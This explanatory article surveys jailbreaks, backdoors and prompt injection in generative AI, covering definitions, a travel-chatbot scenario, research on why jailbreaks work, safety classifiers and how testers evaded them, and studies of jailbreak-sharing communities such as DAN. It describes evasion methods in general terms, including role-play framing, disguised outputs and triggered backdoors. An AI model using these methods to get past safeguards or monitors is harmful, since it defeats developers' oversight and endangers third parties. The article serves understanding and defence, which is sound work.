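# Jailbreaks and backdoors in generative AI: how they spread and what attackers do with them

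## What are jailbreaks and backdoors, and how do they differ?

Jailbreaks and backdoors are attacks on generative artificial intelligence, which produces text, images, code and other media. A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model or the software around it, and that stays inactive until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears.

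Jailbreaks and backdoors both make a model do something its developer never intended, and news reports often conflate them. They differ in who carries out the attack and who it harms. The person who jailbreaks a model is usually its user, and any victims are other people, such as someone who receives a fraudulent message. A backdoor comes from someone who tampered with the model earlier, and it can make the model work against a user who has done nothing unusual and suspects nothing.

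Most known cases involve large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code, in reply to an input called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs.

### How a chatbot is built, and where attacks enter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than a hundred experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text, much of it from the public internet. During pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, while the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The result is a base model with broad knowledge and no particular tendency to withhold it.

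Models learn to refuse requests later, in post-training. Developers show the base model examples of the answers they want, then reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not, until the model declines requests such as help with a fraud. Most of the model's underlying knowledge remains. Attackers can therefore target this layer of training to recover the harmful capabilities, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes their taxonomy of attacks, which is the closest the field has to an official set of definitions.

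Next, developers turn the model into a product. They usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input, and they may add a filter that checks inputs and outputs. After deploying the product, they monitor how people use it. Safeguards are all the parts of this process that keep a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters, and account monitoring.

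A developer can deploy a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send prompts to the model. That software identifies itself with an API key, a credential that also determines which account is billed. The developer can instead publish the model's parameters. Anyone can then download, run and alter this open-weight model, and nobody can recall it. Some people alter open-weight models until they rarely refuse requests, or choose ones that already refused few. These are called uncensored models.

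Several organisations often contribute to one AI product. For example, one company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may use it to build a customer-service chatbot. A product that passes its customers' requests to someone else's model, usually with added instructions, is called a wrapper service. The company responsible to the customer may know very little about how the model was made.

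An attacker can get in at almost any point along this line, and Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by the kind of control each one requires. Someone who can slip material into the training data can poison the data. Someone who can change the parameters, for instance by tampering with a model before passing it on, can poison the model directly. Both happen before the user starts chatting. Once the chatbot is running, anyone with ordinary access to the chat window can attempt a jailbreak. Someone with no access to the chatbot may still control a web page or document that the model will read, and can use it to attempt an attack called prompt injection.

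### What counts as a jailbreak

NIST's glossary describes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" that is "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's main user and works through the prompt. The user might wrap the forbidden request in role-play, put it into a code or a less common language, or approach it by small steps over a long conversation. The model itself doesn't change, so the same parameters produce both the refusal and the answer. Jailbreaks work because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can handle.

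Vassilev and colleagues assign jailbreaks a separate goal, "misuse enablement". The other goals in their scheme are disabling a system, corrupting its output and extracting confidential information, all of which harm the system, its owner or its users. A jailbreaker mostly wants the system to work normally, but without its restrictions.

The term "jailbreak" may have first meant breaking out of a "jail", the part of the file system to which Unix-like operating systems can confine a program. iPhone owners made the term famous after 2007 by removing Apple's restrictions to install software the company had not approved. By early 2023 journalists were applying it to ChatGPT. People who jailbreak phones and chatbots both remove limits that a manufacturer set, but a jailbroken phone seldom hurts anyone other than its user.

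A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, while a narrow one unlocks only one answer or a small group of them. Where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice. In early 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported on a two-month contest in which it counted a jailbreak as universal only if one method got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that a method that worked on some of the ten would also have shown a worrying gap. Anthropic has since written that the field has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

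In June 2026, that lack of agreement led to two models being taken off the market. The US government put export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Because Anthropic could not immediately check its customers' nationality, it cut off access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it understood that officials had acted because they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic called the method narrow and said it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

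Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report behind the order, denied that this was a bypass. In her account, which Willison quotes, researchers gave the model code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned the output by hand into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris considers this everyday work for defenders. However, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that in one case the model supplied an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw.

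NIST's definition does not settle whether this was a jailbreak, because it depends on intent, and a request to repair code can come from a defender or an attacker. The label is defensible because a change of wording did get past a refusal, but readers can infer very little about danger from it. Anthropic maintained that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. To judge the danger of a reported jailbreak, readers need to know what the model produced and whether it was easy to get elsewhere.

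### What counts as a backdoor

Vassilev and colleagues define a backdoor poisoning attack as one that makes a model behave as the attacker chooses when an input follows a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or some other condition. In their simplest example, an attacker interferes with the training of a program that labels pictures, so that it gives the attacker's chosen label to any picture with a small square of white pixels but labels other pictures correctly. In a language model, a phrase might trigger a false summary or insecure code.

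A backdoor is also called a trojan, and NIST's entry for that term adds that the trigger has to be rare in normal use. If the trigger were common, the model would misbehave often and somebody would notice.

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change its behaviour. It is one way of planting a backdoor, and writers often confuse the two, but the change need not be hidden or wait for a trigger. In 2016, Twitter users openly poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay without creating a backdoor, by talking to it while it was learning from them. Microsoft took it down in less than a day. An attacker who has the model itself can install a backdoor without touching anyone else's training data. Attackers who do use poisoning may need only a few hundred documents, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

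A backdoor can also serve as a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues describe a planted word or phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, so anyone who knows it can add it to a harmful request and the model will comply. Backdoors usually threaten the model's user, but in this case the user triggers the backdoor knowingly and the victims are again third parties.

Reports also use "backdoor" in other senses. In ordinary computer security, where the term is much older, it means malware, or a secret feature of a program, that lets an intruder into a computer without the normal login. When a security company reports that criminals used a chatbot to write a backdoor, the backdoor is the code the chatbot produced, which sits on a victim's machine, and there may be nothing wrong with the chatbot's own parameters. People also use the word loosely for any way around a rule, so a headline about "a backdoor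 in ChatGPT" may describe an ordinary jailbreak, where nobody has planted anything.

A downloaded model file can contain both a planted behaviour and conventional malware. The malware may run when someone opens the file and give an intruder control of the computer, while the model still answers questions normally. Security scanners can look for such code, but Vassilev and colleagues write that defenders need new methods for behaviour hidden in the model's parameters.

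### Where prompt injection fits

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. This works because an LLM receives instructions and data as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Like a jailbreak, the attack happens while the model is in use and does not change its parameters, but the person harmed is often a user who made an innocent request, as with many backdoors.

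NIST's full name for this is indirect prompt injection. In the direct version, the user types the overriding instructions. Willison complained in January 2024 that NIST's edition of that time wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, separate the two by target. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins a stranger's text to its developer's trusted instructions, and Willison argues that an attack without this joining is not prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model.

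The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under direct prompting attacks instead, which addresses most of the objection. The categories still overlap, because an attacker can hide a jailbreak inside an injected document.

Attacks can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning it is connected to tools that let it carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. A hidden instruction can then lead to stolen files as well as a bad answer. Researchers usually measure all these kinds of attack by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4 operating a computer, safeguards raised the share of prompt injections that the system withstood from 71% to 89%, leaving an attack success rate of 11%. Willison remarked that in application security even withstanding 99% of attacks is a failing grade,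 which seems fair when an attacker can send one hidden instruction to thousands of inboxes.

### The attacks compared

The differences matter most to the people who have to detect an attack and clean up after it. Most of the detail here on access and repair comes from Vassilev and colleagues.

| | Jailbreak | Backdoor | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | During use | Before use, in training or when someone alters a finished model or its software; the trigger sets it off later | During use, when the model reads the tampered material |
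| Access the attacker needs | The ability to send prompts | Control of some training data, of the parameters or of the surrounding software | Control of a page, file or message that the model will read |
| Who is deceived or harmed | Usually third parties; the user is the attacker | Often the user, and the company that installed the model; third parties if the trigger switches off refusals | Often the user |
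| How long it lasts | Usually one conversation, though others can reuse the method until developers block it | As long as anyone runs the altered model, in every copy | As long as the material stays where models read it |
| How it shows | Forbidden content in the conversation, where monitoring may catch it | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests can miss it | Answers or actions that the user did not ask for; the instructions may be invisible to people |
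| How people repair it | More training, better filters, bans on accounts | Detect it, then prune, retrain or replace the model | Remove the material, filter what the model reads, limit what it may do |

Jailbreaks and backdoors differ most in how they are repaired. A company that runs its own model can respond to a jailbreak by changing the safeguards for all users at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted its controls on 30 June and that access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. By then, the company had prepared a version with an improved safety classifier, a filter that separates permitted from forbidden content. The response to a disputed jailbreak therefore took less than three weeks, including the time spent on politics.

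With a backdoor, by contrast, the defender first has to find out that it exists. Most published detection methods come from work on image classifiers with fixed triggers, and Vassilev and colleagues expect them to work less well on subtler kinds. Releasing a repaired version of an open-weight model doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### One chatbot, attacked in different ways

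Suppose a travel firm rents a model from a large developer through an API, writes a system prompt about bookings and refunds, and puts the resulting chatbot on its website. A customer asks the chatbot for a phishing message that would get strangers to hand over their bank passwords. Phishing messages are meant to trick people into revealing secrets, sending money or opening harmful files. The model refuses. The customer then presents the request as part of a story and gets the text after several rounds.

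That is a jailbreak, and nobody has deceived the customer. Everyone else who used the chatbot that evening got ordinary answers about refunds. The people at risk are the strangers who will receive the message, most of whom have never visited the firm's website. The firm has to close an account and is left with an embarrassing log, which the developer can use to improve the model's training or adjust a filter.

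To save money, the firm later switches to an open-weight model, which it downloads from a public site. Somebody has tampered with this copy. It behaves like the original on nearly every question, and it passes the firm's tests because none of the test questions contains the trigger, which is the name of one small airline. When a customer asks how to get a refund for a cancelled flight with that airline, the chatbot politely sends her a link to a fake refund page, where she enters her card number.

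The customer asked a fair question without breaking any rule or trying to trick the model, and in the log the answer looks fair too. A filter that searches for dangerous content may therefore find nothing to stop, and there is no abusive account to close. The firm may have trained the model further on its own bookings before launch, but that might not have removed the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived such fine-tuning, and other research in which they survived additional safety training. The firm could discard the model, but it has no reason to until someone works out what the complaints have in common.

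Prompt injection is possible even when the model is sound and the customer is honest. If the chatbot reads hotel reviews from the web, a stranger can hide instructions in a review, and the chatbot may then recommend a fraudulent hotel to the next person who asks. Once the firm knows which review is responsible, it can at least remove that review from what the chatbot reads.

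## Why do jailbreaks work, and how well do safeguards stop them?

The travel firm's customer got a phishing message out of the chatbot by asking for it as part of a story. The model was already capable of writing that message. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, favouring tokens that its training has made likely to follow the text so far. Safety training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request, but it works best for requests that resemble the training examples. A jailbreak is a way of asking that makes some other continuation more likely.

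### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Most explanations go back to *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, which traces jailbreaks to two features of how developers train models. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals usually agree. An attacker can write a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or breaking off where ordinary writing would continue. Training discourages both, sometimes more strongly than it discourages the harmful answer.

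Wei and colleagues checked this by keeping the form of an attack but changing its instruction so that it no longer discouraged the model from refusing. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, stopped giving the harmful answers.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore learn to read an unusual format or encoding without ever seeing a refusal in it. It then understands a request written that way and responds as if it had no safety training.

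Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests that Wei and colleagues tried on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They also succeeded on all 32 requests from the developers' own safety tests, which the developers had specifically tried to defend against. The scoring was lenient, since any on-topic answer counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

Both models are long obsolete, but researchers can still test the paper's prediction that larger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, and making a model larger does not change that. A more capable model also has more abilities for safety training to cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

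The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. The science scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the effort a developer had put into its defences mattered most. A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance when it understands a language that the weaker program monitoring it does not.

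*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also gives some direct support to *Jailbroken*'s account of mismatched generalisation. It reports that techniques a model withstands one at a time can succeed in combination, because the safety training didn't cover the combination. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls *Jailbroken*'s two causes a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers do not yet understand well why particular attacks work. That seems right, because the two causes classify known jailbreaks convincingly but don't allow a developer to predict which wording will succeed next.

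### When the same request can be lawful or criminal

Even if a model's safety training generalised perfectly, it could not reliably tell whether some requests were legitimate. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester and an intruder may both ask a model to find the flaw in a login page and show that someone could exploit it. The tester has the owner's permission, but the model cannot verify that from the conversation alone.

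A model can't tell from a user's message whether they are authorised to carry out a security test, because anyone can claim to have a contract or paste in a letter of authorisation. If it accepts such claims, it will help intruders who make them, but disregarding them would make it of little use to testers. More training won't help, because the input doesn't show whether the user is really authorised.

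Safeguards work better on some subjects than others, partly because some requests have fewer harmless uses. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse may be easier to block in those cases. Few people have an innocent need for help with a biological weapon, but according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the security skills of Anthropic's strongest models are useful to both attackers and security professionals.

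A company can check a customer's identity outside the conversation, before the model receives a request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports the company's safety tests, directs people with legitimate offensive security work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, through a Cyber Verification Program. Someone who stole an approved customer's password would get the same access.

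### Filters outside the model

Developers of the best-defended models now supplement refusals with classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that filter inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the ones Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's method starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry, and what is not, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for both categories. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and rewrites some as known kinds of jailbreak, to cover more of the ways people might ask. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer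 as the model writes it, updating its score at every token and cutting the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

Such a classifier has one task and does not also have to help the user, so an attacker has fewer competing objectives to exploit. It can still receive inputs unlike any in its training data.

Anthropic tested a prototype in the two-month contest mentioned earlier. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that contestants spent about 4,700 hours on it, but claim only "over 3,000" because the estimate is so uncertain. None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. One seemed to, but Anthropic then found that a server fault had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

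The focus is on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues assume, based on their most successful contestant, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. An attacker who can keep trying will do better.

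The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a lighter version with rules about chemical weapons only. It cut the success rate of a prepared set of jailbreak attempts, including some kinds that were not in its training, from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. These are good results, but this was not the version that people had failed to break in the contest, and it had been tested only against the prepared attacks.

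### The 2026 version

Human testers later got past filters that were practical to use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four universal jailbreaks of a system with separate input and output classifiers, and they took 27 hours on average to find. The output classifier checked answers without the question, so an answer could look harmless if the prompt had told the model to disguise it. A request scattered through innocent material could also get past the input classifier.

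A model jailbroken through disguise may also give noticeably worse advice than the same model answering freely. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of this family to a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap between the two scores suggests that attackers can look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

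Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the question. It worked better but needed 50% more computing. To reduce that, the company added an initial screen that uses little computing, so that the exchange classifier checks only the exchanges the screen flags as suspicious.

In the final version the screen is a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, at every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

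p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* and *b* are learned during training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, its scores are averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. When the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier reads it, and the final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. This pair outperformed two ordinary classifiers used together because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

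The table gives the results for each stage. A "serious flaw" here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Attack queries | Serious flaws found | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
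| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system needs only about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for a second check. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the system, took 30 hours to find the one serious flaw, and found no universal jailbreak.

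The gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous version's rate, testers would have found one or two serious flaws in 198,000 queries, so finding one is no evidence of improvement. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found about four, which suggests an improvement over that design. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the third system in the table, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but its own rebuilt copy of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the fall came from something other than the new architecture.

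### How long experts need

Developers choose their own tests, so outside measurements are stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has published the longest series of these measurements. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* (2024) reported on the institute's early tests of four models, in which basic jailbreaks obtained harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers made five attempts with each.

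The institute has since timed its experts on two leading systems released six months apart, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method that worked across requests about biological misuse. The later one took more than seven hours and required the expert to invent a new method. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. It has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

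The fortyfold difference compares only two systems on one well-guarded subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, puts the time needed to jailbreak the latest models at about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company, and closer to 10 minutes for some kinds of harmful request. Davies notes that a model can look very robust in its developer's report and still produce toxic text that people post online within days, because the developer focused its protection on other subjects.

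OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with safeguards that the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) presents as the company's strongest yet. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated its defences several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. Penligent, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's documentation that the institute also found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked those particular attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

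The drop from seven hours of expert labour in 2025 to six in 2026 doesn't show that safeguards got weaker, because the 2026 figure is for security work, which is harder to guard than biology. Hours of expert labour may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

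FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures the cost in money instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tried to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, testing them under identical conditions. It succeeded with xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but failed with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result for GPT-5.6 does not necessarily contradict the institute's, because OpenAI had repaired the earlier breaches by then and the two groups used different methods and budgets. The difference between companies is the more useful finding, since an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

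The newest data also has a gap, because the institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, for example, uses these layers on Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026 and considers dangerous without them. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which is available to vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted. The public gets Fable 5, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Other classifiers check for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers and for work on building rival frontier models.

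The cybersecurity filter follows the design that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which a probe screens everything and a trained classifier then examines what the probe flags. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 instead of being refused outright. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) overstates the limits of Opus 4.8 by describing it as incapable of completing such requests. On a benchmark that awards up to 16 marks for progress in building an exploit, Opus 4.8 averages 5.56 and Mythos 5 averages 10.75, according to the Anthropic system card. An attacker who triggers the filter therefore loses about half of Mythos 5's performance on that test.

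In the same benchmark, the filter flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody in those episodes was trying to hide anything, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter resists jailbreaks, and an attacker could do a good deal of preparatory work in 27 turns. SecurityWeek reports that outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on deliberate attacks without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and others had also found none in thousands of hours of testing. The company still thinks it is probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out.

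Part of this resistance comes from blocking more than necessary. In its account of the June suspension, Anthropic says it sets the filter to also block requests that are probably innocent, as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak may then unlock some of these requests without reaching anything dangerous. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

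Users notice when their requests are handed to the weaker model. SecurityWeek reports that at least 95% of sessions ran without any handover. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, according to VKTR. These rates aren't comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session contains many requests and the filters cover more subjects, but they show how much more safeguards can disrupt use when a developer is worried.

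After researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the export controls, Anthropic improved its classifier. The new version blocks the method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic says even its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the exploit in Amazon's report. The company therefore made Fable 5 less convenient for programmers in order to withhold an exploit that was available elsewhere.

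### What a small error rate means at scale

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. The filter stops 950 harmful requests and lets 50 through. It also blocks about 50,000 harmless requests (0.05% of 99,999,000), which make up more than 98% of all the requests it blocks.

The filter misclassifies only one innocent request in 2,000 (0.05%), but innocent requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so it misclassifies about 50 innocent requests for every harmful one it receives. The 95% and 0.05% rates are similar to published results from different systems, the first in the 2025 test on chemical weapons and the second in the 2026 trial.

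An operator can catch more harmful requests by lowering the score at which the filter blocks. Suppose this raises the catch rate to 99% and the wrongful block rate to 0.5%. The service would then stop 40 more harmful requests and turn away another 450,000 innocent ones. Hardly anyone would accept that many wrongful blocks to stop 40 attempts at phishing messages, but many people might accept them to stop 40 questions from someone building a weapon, which helps explain why developers keep their strictest filters for a few subjects. At the 2025 prototype's refusal rate of 44%, the service would turn away about 44 million requests.

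Safeguards burden some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general, so a filter will block a chemistry student far more often than someone planning a holiday. Handing blocked requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, reduces this burden because the student still gets an answer.

The 95% figure also overstates the filter's protection, because a blocked attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but retrying still improves the attacker's odds, so companies also watch for accounts that keep triggering the filter and ban them.

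### Why the outer layers don't bind open-weight models

The developer runs the classifiers, the probe and the handover to a weaker model on its own computers, and keeps the account records there too. These safeguards are separate from the model's parameters, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves doesn't get them. The publisher can supply a filter with the model, but the user can leave the filter out, and nobody sees how many times the user tries a request.

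An open-weight model's trained refusals do come with the download, because they are in the parameters, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques remove them cheaply. The institute found that experts broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones, though they broke some weakly defended closed models about as quickly. Companies that let customers retrain a closed model through an API create a milder form of the same problem.

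Researchers have therefore looked at the earliest stage of development, where leaving certain harmful material out of the training data may prevent a model from ever learning what a jailbreak would extract. The institute describes early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the method can be in practice.

How much jailbreaks and safeguards matter depends on what open-weight models can do. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Strong safeguards on a closed model can therefore keep a new ability from most attackers for a while. The institute calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders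 can use the same ability and governments can prepare.

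## Where are jailbreaks shared, and by whom?

An expert may need hours to find a jailbreak for a well-defended model, but someone who receives a copy can use it in minutes. How long safeguards delay attackers therefore depends partly on how many people share the jailbreaks they find and how long a shared jailbreak keeps working.

People began sharing jailbreaks within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), a study of people who attack language models, started in late 2022, before the activity had an agreed name. The best-known early jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. Users asked ChatGPT to play a character exempt from OpenAI's rules, and in some versions the character lost imaginary points for each refusal. The role-play creates the competing objectives described earlier, because the model can refuse only by dropping the role the user gave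 it.

Much of the early discussion took place on Reddit, a site divided into user-run forums called subreddits. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) reports how often jailbreak-related terms appeared in 56,409 posts from r/ChatGPT and 9,815 from r/OpenAI, as of March 2023. Most of the jailbreak discussion was about DAN.

### A year of shared prompts

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed record of this period. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places: three subreddits, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-collection websites and two public datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (about 9%) were jailbreaks. The researchers identified them mainly by the labels users had given the prompts. Three people who independently classified a sample of 400 prompts agreed with each other almost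 perfectly. Because the labels show only what a prompt was for, the count may include jailbreaks that didn't work.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of those (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that most contributors were amateurs. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific, a Discord user, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

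To see which prompts descended from one another, Shen and colleagues counted the character changes needed to turn one into another and sorted similar prompts into 131 groups. About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and a group this small typically came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days.

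Shen and colleagues suggest that the large groups spread because their prompts worked, but their tests support this only weakly. On GPT-3.5, prompts from the large groups succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a random sample from the small groups. A catchy name and an early start may have mattered about as much as effectiveness.

Reddit and Discord supplied 62% to 100% of each month's jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September websites supplied more than 75%. The largest source was FlowGPT, a site where users publish and tag prompts, with 405 jailbreaks over the year. Users of such sites had begun to package a jailbreak with a model so visitors did not have to copy anything, and Reddit and Discord became places to advertise these packages.

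Jailbreaks that started on Reddit or Discord took an average of 23 days to reach the websites. One group of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to get to Reddit. Its users had asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. Any count of public posts will therefore miss some jailbreaks, possibly including the ones people value most.

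### How users rate and repair prompts

According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), anyone could submit a prompt to JailbreakChat, a website devoted to jailbreaks, and it went online after brief vetting. Logged-in users could vote it up if it worked or down if it failed, and change their vote later. The site ranked prompts by net votes, so a prompt with many upvotes would stay near the top after it stopped working, until enough voters returned and changed their votes. On other platforms, users reported in the comments whether a prompt still worked.

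These ratings filtered out some jailbreaks that don't work, but left many. For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues gathered 448 jailbreaks from many of the same platforms, excluded those with negative votes, and tried the rest on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The prompts got an answer only 20% to 29% of the time, depending on the kind of prompt, even counting vague and useless answers. Only four prompts averaged above 50% across all three models and all the harmful questions.

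When a prompt fails, users often reword it or make it longer. In Shen and colleagues' collection, the average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, and average length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates. Yu and colleagues found a weak but statistically significant correlation (0.21) between length and success, whereas Shen and colleagues found no significant link. Many versions of DAN differed only in the character's name, and Yu and colleagues found that changing the name made little difference.

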